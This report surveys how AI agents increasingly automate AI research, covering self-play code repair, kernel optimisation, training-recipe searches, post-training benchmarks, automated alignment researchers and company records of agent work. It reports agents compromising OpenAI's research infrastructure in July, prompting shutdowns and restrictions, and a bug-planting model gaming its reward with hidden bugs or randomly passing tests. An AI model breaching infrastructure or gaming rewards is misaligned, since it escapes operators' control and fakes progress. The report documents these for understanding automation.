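*Evo²* (2026) goes further towards training models to improve agents. It records scaffold edits and what happened when an agent used them, then uses these records to train the model that proposes edits and the model that reflects on them. The system outperformed earlier methods on three coding benchmarks. A clean test of recursion would also give the trained and untrained proposers the same starting scaffold and number of edits, then compare the agents they produce.

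### Narrowing and model collapse

A model's output can carry unwanted traits, and it can also be less varied than the data the model learned from. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the previous one. Rare content disappeared first and quality then declined, which they called model collapse.

Rare kinds of bugs can disappear from training data even if every example is correct. Suppose 1% of the bugs in a training set involve time zones, and a model that has learned the proportions perfectly writes 100 bugs for its successor. The chance that none of them involves time zones is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, a successor trained only on those 100 bugs has no examples of time-zone bugs to learn from or pass on.

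The early results depended heavily on discarding the original data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of it in each generation, performance declined only slightly. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding synthetic data to the original data instead of replacing it can keep errors from growing without limit. Companies can also keep collecting new repositories and bug reports. Model collapse is therefore a risk when models train on synthetic data alone, but using some synthetic data does not make it inevitable.

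Verification also helps prevent collapse by removing wrong examples. In their survey, Chen and colleagues link collapse to loops with weak verifiers, and the comparisons by Xiao and colleagues fit that view. A model trained with R-Zero, a self-play method that rewards agreement among the model's own answers, fell slightly on SWE-bench Verified, from 42.6% to 41.8% after three rounds. Scores kept improving with the methods that checked each task by running code.

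But tests can't detect what is missing from a set of bugs, and all 100 bugs in the time-zone example could be valid. Wei and colleagues describe how a bug-planter could earn high rewards indefinitely while teaching nothing new, for instance by hiding one type of bug ever more thoroughly. A planter that controls the tests could even write one that passes at random 20% of the time. They recommend drawing tasks from many real repositories and stopping self-play before the planter finds such strategies.

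Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, observed a milder version of this problem. As a single model learned both to plant and to repair bugs, the bugs it planted became harder but less realistic. The model got better at repairing realistic bugs at first and then got worse, most of all on bugs that people had written or edited. All the planted bugs had passed the validity check, because tests can show that code is broken but not whether a programmer would make that mistake.

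Choi and colleagues then added 900 reference bugs, half written or edited by people. The model practised on some of these and earned extra reward for planting similar ones. Its average repair rate was 7.0 points higher than with ordinary self-play, with gains of 11 points on bugs from models and 3.4 on bugs involving people. The reference bugs came from the same four kinds of source as the test bugs, so the experiment doesn't show how well this protection would extend to other kinds of bug.

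## Experiments in which agents improve training itself

A better training process can help every later run, whereas new practice tasks help only the models that train on them. Researchers have given agents more and more of the work of improving that process, from speeding up one piece of code to planning how to solve an open problem.

### Speeding up existing code

AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind, searches for programs that score well on a measure people have chosen. A fast Gemini model proposes many changes to a program, and a stronger one proposes fewer but better-developed changes. Automatic evaluators run, check and score each new program, and the most promising programs go into later prompts. The agent found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), this made the kernel, a low-level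 routine that runs on the chip, 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

Amdahl's law explains the difference. A 23% speed-up cuts the kernel's running time by about 19%, so a saving of 1% overall implies that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that 5%. With a 1% saving, the invented company that waits 30 days for each training run would get its model about seven hours sooner. If it used those hours for more training instead, the conversion used by Cunningham and colleagues implies a model about 0.06 points better on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or 6% of the improvement from Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8.

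The saving in expert time may matter more. Optimising a kernel took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of skilled work, which frees engineers for other work. Google also adopted a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve that recovers 0.7% of its worldwide computing, and put one of the agent's circuit changes into a forthcoming chip. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for chip design and reported that the payments company Klarna had used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The Gemini and Klarna results are the clearest cases of an agent's work being used to train production models. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini, so in the Gemini case the agent improved the training of the model family it depends on.

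Anthropic repeats a similar test with every model it releases. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up.

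Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it is not a real-world training speed-up. It considers the comparisons between models, and with a person, more informative. Those comparisons also need care, because speed-ups multiply. The person's 4-fold speed-up is two doublings and Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up is 5.7, so measured in doublings the model got nearly three times as far. The comparison also doesn't show how far the person would get in a month.

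### Improving a recipe that people have already optimised

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed level of quality as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Entrants may change the model's architecture, the low-level code and the optimiser, which is the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. People have already found many of the easy gains. METR (2026) classified the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

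Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged all four to be shallow or moderate adaptations of known ideas, but found that recent human records were not very different. One of the agents noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. The Muon optimiser, which a human contributor invented for the speedrun, later helped train two much larger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

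In July, METR (2026) used the contest to compare the cost of progress by agents and people. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value below that budget, and people above it. From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR estimated that each 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. It then ran six agents from record 78 and estimated horizons between $0 and $3,000. At that rate, $3,000 corresponds to a gain of about 1.2%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found only apparent gains that were noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The experiment covered agents working alone, so people using agents might do better.

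Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, ran a simpler version of this research loop in a project called autoresearch. An agent edited a small training program, ran it, kept the changes that helped and tried again. OODA Loop reported that it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy expects every leading AI company to do the same, with groups of agents tuning small models and moving the best ideas to larger ones. He told followers that "it's a lot more complex at scale of course", according to Fortune (2026). The training code for a leading model is orders of magnitude larger than his 630-line program.

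Autoresearch lets the agent rewrite the architecture and the optimiser, but the agent may still do little more than adjust settings. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the agent's edits behaved like a search over numerical settings and did worse than two standard search algorithms.

Prime Intellect, a company that trains models and builds research tools, found a similar limit in a much larger search. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 training runs over two weeks, using about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours. The agents worked on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes and allows changes only to the optimiser, the starting weights and related settings. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

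However, the agents built on ideas that people were publishing during the experiment, and the staff intervened about 100 times to check progress, restart agents or correct them. In one of the four rounds, every idea had to pass a novelty check, and neither Opus nor GPT-5.5 improved on the baseline.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, reports 153 runs with 18 models, without internet access. The longest run lasted more than eight days. The table shows the best run for some of the models.

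| Model or recipe | Training steps needed | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 3,290 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Human record | 2,600 | 100% |

Two runs of the same model could differ by about 54 steps after a day, and Prime Intellect usually continued only the most promising of three or more starts. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 is therefore within the noise, while Fable 5's lead is much larger. Almost every model found similar ideas, and none found a fundamentally new method. The stronger models ran better experiments, measuring the noise themselves, repeating borderline tests and retrying rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed.

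This is some evidence that a more capable model makes research more productive, which is the least certain link in the loop. It covers one small model and one kind of improvement, and Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that the methods would carry over to real training.

### Rewriting the training algorithm

Chi and colleagues argue that compounding self-improvement would have to come mostly from the training algorithm, the rules by which a model learns from its data. Faster code eventually reaches the limits of the chip, and the supply of human-written text is finite. A better algorithm gets more capability from the same amount of computing in every later training run, including the one that produces the next agent.

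Chi and colleagues built their benchmark, AI4AI-Bench, from ten research repositories, each with a different kind of training algorithm or other method of changing a model. An agent has four hours on one GPU to rewrite the code, and can test its ideas without limit in that time on an approximate measure that takes little compute. It submits only the code. For the eight tasks that involve training, Chi and colleagues then ran this code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model on a measure that the agent could not run.

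A score of 0 means the model has learned nothing useful, 0.1 matches the repository's original code under the same conditions, and 1 is a perfect result. The benchmark has no human baseline, so it doesn't show what a researcher could do in the same four hours.

Across 290 attempts by six systems, the mean score was 0.166, and 124 attempts produced something worse than the original code. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. The low scores don't show how far the agents fell short of what was achievable, because a perfect result would often be unrealistic. For example, it could require a small model to solve every problem on a hard programming benchmark.

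Results also varied widely between tasks. In one puzzle task, the original code trains a model by trial and error and reaches a success rate of 17%. Some agents instead generated perfect solutions for the model to imitate, which raised the rate to 100%. This method requires a program that can find perfect solutions, which open-ended research lacks. Without the puzzle task, Opus 5's average would fall to about 0.20. Agents made much less progress when training a model on worked programming solutions. The best attempt raised the score from 12.7% to 13.8%, and most did worse than the original code.

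Chi and colleagues also had a language model classify what each agent changed. Of 263 submissions, 141 changed only how the run was carried out, such as its length or numerical settings. The other 122 changed how the model learned, by altering its objective, update rule or training data. Their mean score was 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. The stronger systems made such changes more often, so the changes may not explain the whole difference. Raising the agents' reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the share of submissions that changed how the model learned from 8% to 64%, and the mean score from 0.094 to 0.196.

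### Post-training a model from start to finish

In AI4AI-Bench, the agent starts from a working training procedure. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent only a base model (pre-trained but not post-trained), a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one GPU. The agent has to find or create the data, choose a method, write the code and manage the training runs. The full test combines four base models (1.7 to 4 billion parameters) and seven target benchmarks, including mathematics, programming, creative writing and medical advice.

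The human comparison is the official post-trained version of each model, which its developer released for general use. The newer scores in the table are for Qwen3-4B and come from *TrainExplorer* (2026), which tested post-training agents on three of the four base models in November.

| Weighted average score, % | March 2026, four base models | November 2026, Qwen3-4B only |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.5 | 4.5 |
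| Best general coding agent | 23.2 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 36.5 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Official version | 51.1 | 44.8 |
| Share of the gap closed | 36% | 79% |

The columns cover different sets of models, so they don't give an exact rate of progress. In the March results, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%.

Some of the gain in March was probably superficial. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, the base models scored 18.1% without any training, which suggests that part of their difficulty came from the expected format. The best agent scored only about five points higher.

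Each side also has an advantage in the comparison with the official versions. Developers spend thousands of GPU-hours on post-training, while the agents had ten. But a developer needs one model that does everything reasonably well, and the agent could train a separate model for each benchmark. One agent's version of Gemma-3-4B scored 89% at calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's own. In November, GPT-5.6 Sol also beat the official Qwen model on this skill, 93.5% to 84.0%, but lost in creative writing, 13.6% to 49.2%. An AI judge checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and flagged runs receive the base model's score.

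### Choosing how to attack an open problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. Researchers had not solved this problem, but the agents had a fixed score to improve. People may one day face the same problem when they supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

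The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion. The main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better, and the agents tried to raise

share of gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% after training on correct labels, a method that brings the student to 70% recovers half the gap.

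Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97%. The computing and model use cost about $18,000. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, and posted their findings in a shared forum. People chose the problem and how to score the results, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague research direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the researchers.

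The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could adapt their methods to the test data. Tasks that played no part in the search are a better test. On such tasks, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming, the latter about double the human result. Another leading method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the programming result worse.

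Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full account says it had recovered 78% of the gap, so the team apparently did not test the 97% method at that scale. The trial itself may also have caused the failure, because the method relies on the strong model's own preferences between answers and the team extracted them in only one simple way.

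A follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used a larger human comparison. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small models. Each proposed training method got about 30 minutes on one GPU. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For seven of the behaviours, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety also had up to eight hours to develop an idea.

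The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts on each behaviour. Thirty runs that started from the researchers' ideas showed no clear advantage over 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

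### Editing weights and training a successor

Agents can also change a model's weights without ordinary training. One task in AI4AI-Bench is to combine 72 versions of an image model by averaging their weights. One agent built a tool that scored a new mixture in 0.38 seconds instead of about 190, then used it to compare ways of choosing the mixture. The best accuracy any agent achieved was 70.1%, compared with 68.6% for a plain average.

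In another task, the agent removes weights from a language model with 6.7 billion parameters while trying to preserve its ability to predict text. One agent improved the result by choosing which weights to remove and then training the remaining ones. This lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 53.4 to about 13.

One method from the weak-supervision study searched over weights more directly. It made small random changes to weights added to the student model and favoured changes that made the model's answers more confident and consistent. Combined with other techniques, this recovered 93% of the performance gap. In all of these experiments, the agent edited a separate, small model rather than its own weights.

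Another approach is to train agents to be better at training models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) presents a system that generates runnable post-training tasks and collects traces of agents working on them, which a model can then learn from. Most earlier attempts to raise scores on PostTrainBench improved the agent's scaffold, whereas this method aims to train the skill into the model's weights. A model with that skill could help post-train its successor, but PostTrainBench only tests post-training on base models with at most 4 billion parameters.

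Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a step of this kind on a much more capable model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores two points higher than Sonnet 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The early version had received some initial training in good behaviour but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method.

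In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit of the ten bad behaviours. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full production training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5's version remained an experiment, but the result shows that a model can do a substantial part of one training stage for a stronger successor, at least on behaviours that an audit can score. The audit did not measure whether the successor became better at AI research.

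## Company records of agents writing code and running experiments

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose a task and a way to score it before the agent began. Inside an AI company, agents work on whatever the staff give them, and some of that work goes directly into the next model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published figures on their agents' work in 2026. Between them, the companies count lines of code, code changes, hours, dollars, finished tasks and experiments, and similar-looking figures are often defined differently.

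### The share of code that AI writes

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code. The figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines, and the code not credited to Claude includes files that other software generated automatically.

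The count also leaves out much of the code researchers write, such as short scripts that test an idea but never reach production. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said that Claude's share is 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

At Google, AI generates 75% of new code and developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% a year later. The 75% figure covers the whole company, and most of Google's engineers don't build AI models.

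Figures for Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, are more relevant to the development cycle. According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business news site, AI wrote 91.3% of the laboratory's code changes as of September, but only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add a change to the codebase) were "fully autonomous". The other 88.1% needed a person to steer or contribute. A main finding on AI research in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is that some components are becoming automated while people remain involved.

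A merge request counts as fully autonomous if a person gave the agent instructions fewer than three times. It can qualify after two long corrections but not after three brief clarifications. Huxiu describes people in the 88.1% as setting directions, correcting agents repeatedly and sometimes rewriting core modules by hand. These tasks take very different amounts of work, which a count of instructions doesn't measure.

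The 91.3% and 88.1% figures mostly describe the same changes, though they seem contradictory. If both percentages refer to the same set, AI wrote about 91% of the changes, 79% with at least three human instructions and 12% with fewer, and people wrote most of the remaining 9%.

Meta has used two other measures, according to internal documents described in TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Meta's figures in the table are targets for particular groups of engineers, not results.

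| Company and date | What the percentage counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Merged lines of production code traced to Claude | Over 80% |
| Google, 2026 | New code that AI generates and developers review | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2026 | Code changes that AI mainly wrote | 91.3% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2026 | Merge requests with fewer than three human instructions | 11.9% |
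| Meta, target for late 2025 | Code changes made with an agent's help | 55% |
| Meta, target for early 2026 | Engineers who use AI to write over 75% of the code they commit | 65% |

A company whose agents contribute one line to each code change could meet Meta's first target but might score zero on Google DeepMind's measure of autonomy.

A better coding agent can help a competitor build its next model. The Decoder cites a Business Insider report that some Google DeepMind employees may use Anthropic's Claude Code. When they do, improvements to Claude help build the next Gemini rather than the next Claude.

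### Eight times as much code per engineer

The eightfold increase that Kwa analysed is in the code a typical Anthropic engineer merged per day, from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026. Elsewhere in its essay, Anthropic compares the present with 2021–2025. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and rose during 2025, so an eightfold increase over 2021–2025 would be slightly more impressive than one over 2024. Growth began when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and sped up in 2026 as models worked alone for longer.

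Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold figure is almost certainly higher than the true gain in productivity. It also says it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they produce.

After an eightfold increase, an engineer who merged 100 lines of code a day in 2024 would now merge 800. If Claude writes 80% of them, the other 160 exceed the engineer's entire earlier output. If Claude writes 90%, 80 lines remain. This calculation is rough, because some of the lines not credited to Claude are also Claude's or come from other software, and one Anthropic employee reported writing no code for about five months. But most of Claude's code clearly adds to what engineers used to produce, and the value of that extra code depends on what it does.

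Agents sometimes do work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that together cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other software uses its models, by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, or about one fix per working day, which is a believable pace for tracing bugs through unfamiliar code. But Anthropic had long put off this kind of cleanup and was unlikely to assign an engineer to it for four years, so the fixes, though useful, did not speed up development of the next model by that much.

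According to Anthropic, many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though they didn't all agree. Poorly structured code may pass every test and still slow down whoever changes it next, including a later agent.

### Hours and dollars of agent work

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this is almost 25 agent-hours per human workday, or about one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

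The increase came partly from running agents in parallel. OpenAI reports that a growing number of researchers run four or more at once, counting the subagents their agents launch. Four agents that work for an hour on the same problem add four hours to the total, even if the researcher uses only one of the answers.

Use also varies widely among researchers. The median researcher used agents only modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth of tokens a day. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, infers that a few people are comfortable directing many agents while most use them more sparingly. A minority of researchers may therefore account for much of the average of 3.1 agent-workdays.

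These dollar figures are based on the prices outside customers pay, so they measure the volume of tokens used, not what OpenAI spent on computing. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The data cover most agent use.

Heavy token use can come from hard problems or from waste. *The RSI Tax* reports that a simple way of updating an agent matched the accuracy of more elaborate methods with about a third of the tokens. If OpenAI's researchers adopted a similarly efficient method, their measured token use would fall with no loss to their research.

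### What the agents do

OpenAI sorted the tokens by purpose, using a classification from Epoch AI that divides AI research and development into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and evaluations, analysing results, and communicating them. In January, code for research and infrastructure accounted for the largest share of tokens. By August, use had grown in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a minimal part of what agents produced.

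Monitoring and troubleshooting matter more for the cycle than their share of tokens suggests, because an agent that finds out why a run has failed can shorten delays that faster coding can't. In the hypothetical company described earlier, for example, faster coding did not shorten the 30-day wait for training.

Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the incident. Claude examined the running jobs and tested one environment setting at a time until it traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with an estimated two to three days for a person. The task suited an agent because there were many possible causes, each test was quick, and it was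 easy to tell whether a job had crashed.

OpenAI reported in February 2026 that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex had helped debug that model's own training. An unfinished model can assist in its own development, so some of the benefit of its improved abilities can come within the same generation instead of the next. The size of the benefit in this case depends on how long the bugs would otherwise have lasted and how much they would have harmed the final model.

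Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that AI systems help scientists design, train, debug and improve the next generation of systems, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

OpenAI also has evidence that its researchers are asking colleagues for less technical help. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team ended its sessions to spend the time improving systems. Posts also declined in a main internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical support. As far as OpenAI knows, researchers did not take their questions to another channel staffed by people.

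The drop in questions is better evidence of useful work than running time, because researchers with a broken experiment have little reason to stop asking for help unless they have found it elsewhere. It also shows saved time for both the researchers who used to wait for answers and the specialists who gave them. But better documentation or more reliable software could also have reduced the number of questions.

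### How often the agents succeed

Anthropic put Claude's success rate on the company's most open-ended tasks at 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. These tasks have no clear specification, and the engineer doesn't know in advance what the answer looks like. They are the hardest of four groups and include the diagnosis of the crashing jobs.

A Claude model judges each session and records a success if the agent clearly accomplished what the user wanted without needing correction. This standard is strict in that it excludes sessions where the agent finished the job after being corrected. The judge may still be lenient, because Iacob and colleagues found signs that AI reviewers favour AI-written work, and a judge that reads a session may miss a fault that appears only weeks later.

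Even with a perfect judge, some of the improvement would come from engineers learning which problems Claude handles well and how to describe them. Engineers may also respond to a better model by giving it harder problems, which would hide some of its progress. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the rates in the short term. A fixed set of tasks would avoid this, but it would no longer show how agents perform on the company's current work.

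OpenAI also uses an AI system to classify sessions, and sorts them by how long the task would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of difficulty. The analysis includes only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine. This makes each verdict more reliable but may favour tasks with a clear result, such as writing a program that runs, over tasks such as interpreting a puzzling experiment.

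OpenAI counts a task as successful even if a person intervened, and people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If those interventions were corrections, Anthropic's judge would have counted most of these successes as failures. A higher success rate at one company is therefore not evidence that its agents are better.

### More experiments and more computing

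The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The increase coincided with growing use of Codex, the company's coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its available computing power also grew significantly.

If a company doubles its supply of chips and each experimenter then runs twice as many experiments, the total number of experiments isn't enough to determine whether agents contributed. The extra chips may account for the whole increase, or the staff may have been too busy to use them without agents, in which case the company needed both. The company could get better evidence by comparing researchers with the same computing budget before and after they started using agents, though early adopters may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

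The size of experiments also matters, because small ones may reveal little about the largest models. A hundred small tests may use as much computing as one large test, but they add a hundred to a count of experiments instead of one. If agents encouraged researchers to run many small tests, the count would rise whether or not the researchers learned anything about large models.

The record month was also unusual because OpenAI discovered on July 20 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. From July 20 to August 6, tests of safety and security improvements used most of the computing for reinforcement-learning experiments (training by trial and error) on models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced model. Further restrictions on Astra followed on August 7. Over the next week, the number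 of processors assigned to that class fell by another 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss.

Total activity in these workloads therefore barely changed, although much of it had moved to other models. Experiments on an older model can still lead to better methods for the next one, but the total does not measure how many did.

### The automated research intern

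OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached a goal it set the previous autumn, an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Kahn, this system would choose its own research questions and need less supervision when running experiments.

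Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment itself. It also stressed that the definition is heavily qualified, covering only well-defined tasks that take days instead of months and are done under a person's direction. It added that the evidence in the announcement is mostly about spending and volume.

The objection to the evidence is fair. Running time and token use don't measure whether an agent can finish a research task, and the success rates come from OpenAI's own classifier. The claim is still plausible, because Anthropic's agents did roughly this kind of research in the weak-supervision study after people had supplied the problem, the scoring and a general direction.

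The definition doesn't specify how reliable the system has to be. An intern that completes one in three assignments may still save time if a researcher can quickly recognise the good results, as with the tests in the earlier sections. If every result needs a day of checking, the same intern could take more time than it saves. Reliability and the time needed to check results matter at least as much for loop gain as the longest task a system has completed.

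### Volume and value

OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 was based on how long agents ran, and an agent can run for a day without producing anything that people keep. Readers easily mistake this kind of measure for one of achievement. Kahn, for example, reported the ratio as more than three days of research output for every day of human work.

Code output has also risen outside AI companies. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, received about one billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, according to figures that Anthropic cites. That is about fourteen times the 2025 rate, but the value programmers create has probably not grown as much. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, saw OpenAI's rising use of agents as the same change that nearly everyone in software went through that year. A company that makes ordinary business software could report similar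 increases without improving any AI model.

Measures can also become less informative when a company makes them targets. An engineer at Meta whose team must use AI for most of its code has a reason to ask an agent for changes that would be quicker to make by hand. Anthropic's staff don't face that incentive over lines of code, but the company still chose which figures to publish, as OpenAI and Google did. Any of the three might have left out figures that looked unimpressive or revealed too much to competitors.

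*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of metrics because existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. Company records help because they describe real work. They are less useful for measuring the wider effects that the metrics are also meant to track, such as whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety research.

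A record that followed individual changes through to the next model would be more informative about the development cycle. OpenAI describes much of its research as trying to get a new improvement into one of its core models, which requires a good idea, an evaluation, infrastructure for testing at scale and a successful training run. A company could count the improvements that complete this path, estimate how much each adds to the model, and note which steps agents carried out. It could then compare the total gain with the staff and computing used. The record would include lines of code and agent-hours only as inputs.

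## Company records of what people still check and decide

People at AI companies still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to the AI Security Institute's November 2026 primer, although AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects. OpenAI described its research in almost the same words in September, so the two statements may not be independent. OpenAI added that people decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

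Outsiders have few ways to check such statements. Toner and colleagues say public evidence on AI R&D automation depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Even evaluators with inside access can't always publish what they see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

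### Choosing what to work on

OpenAI found that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the tokens agents produce. This is weak evidence that people do most of the planning, because token counts are a poor measure of influence. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens of code and a 500-token recommendation on what to try next, planning is about 0.5% of its output, even if the researcher spends a month following the recommendation.

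Anthropic staff who work with capable models now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so someone has to choose among them. Anthropic considers people better than models, for now, at picking important problems, deciding whether to believe a result and knowing when to abandon an approach.

One objection to Anthropic's account of its progress is that these judgements are the most important part of research. Anthropic replies that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. It estimates that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. By Amdahl's law, if that share is 5% and agents do everything else instantly, research labour could still become up to 20 times as productive, or about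 11 times if the share is 9%.

Both limits are far above the estimates of current uplift. But they rest on the assumption that each advance needs as much direction as before, and when experiments are easy to run, people may have many more results to interpret. A bad choice of direction also wastes computing time, even if an agent writes the code quickly. OpenAI expects that the hardest tasks to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

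### A test of research judgement

Anthropic tested how well Claude chooses the next step in an investigation. It used sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In each session, Anthropic picked a moment when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better step.

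Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, suggested a better next move than the researcher's in 51% of 129 such moments. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so in 64%. But in a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

The way Anthropic chose the moments explains much of the difference. When a researcher's choice has turned out badly, even a mediocre adviser will often suggest something better. Neither percentage therefore applies to ordinary research, which mixes good and bad choices. If a fraction q of decisions resemble the first set and the rest resemble the second, then

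share of decisions on which the model does better = 0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

The model's choices would be better than the researchers' more than half the time only if q, the share of decisions in which researchers go astray, were above about 68%. The calculation is rough because many decisions fall between the two sets and the 20% figure covers the models in general, not just the best one.

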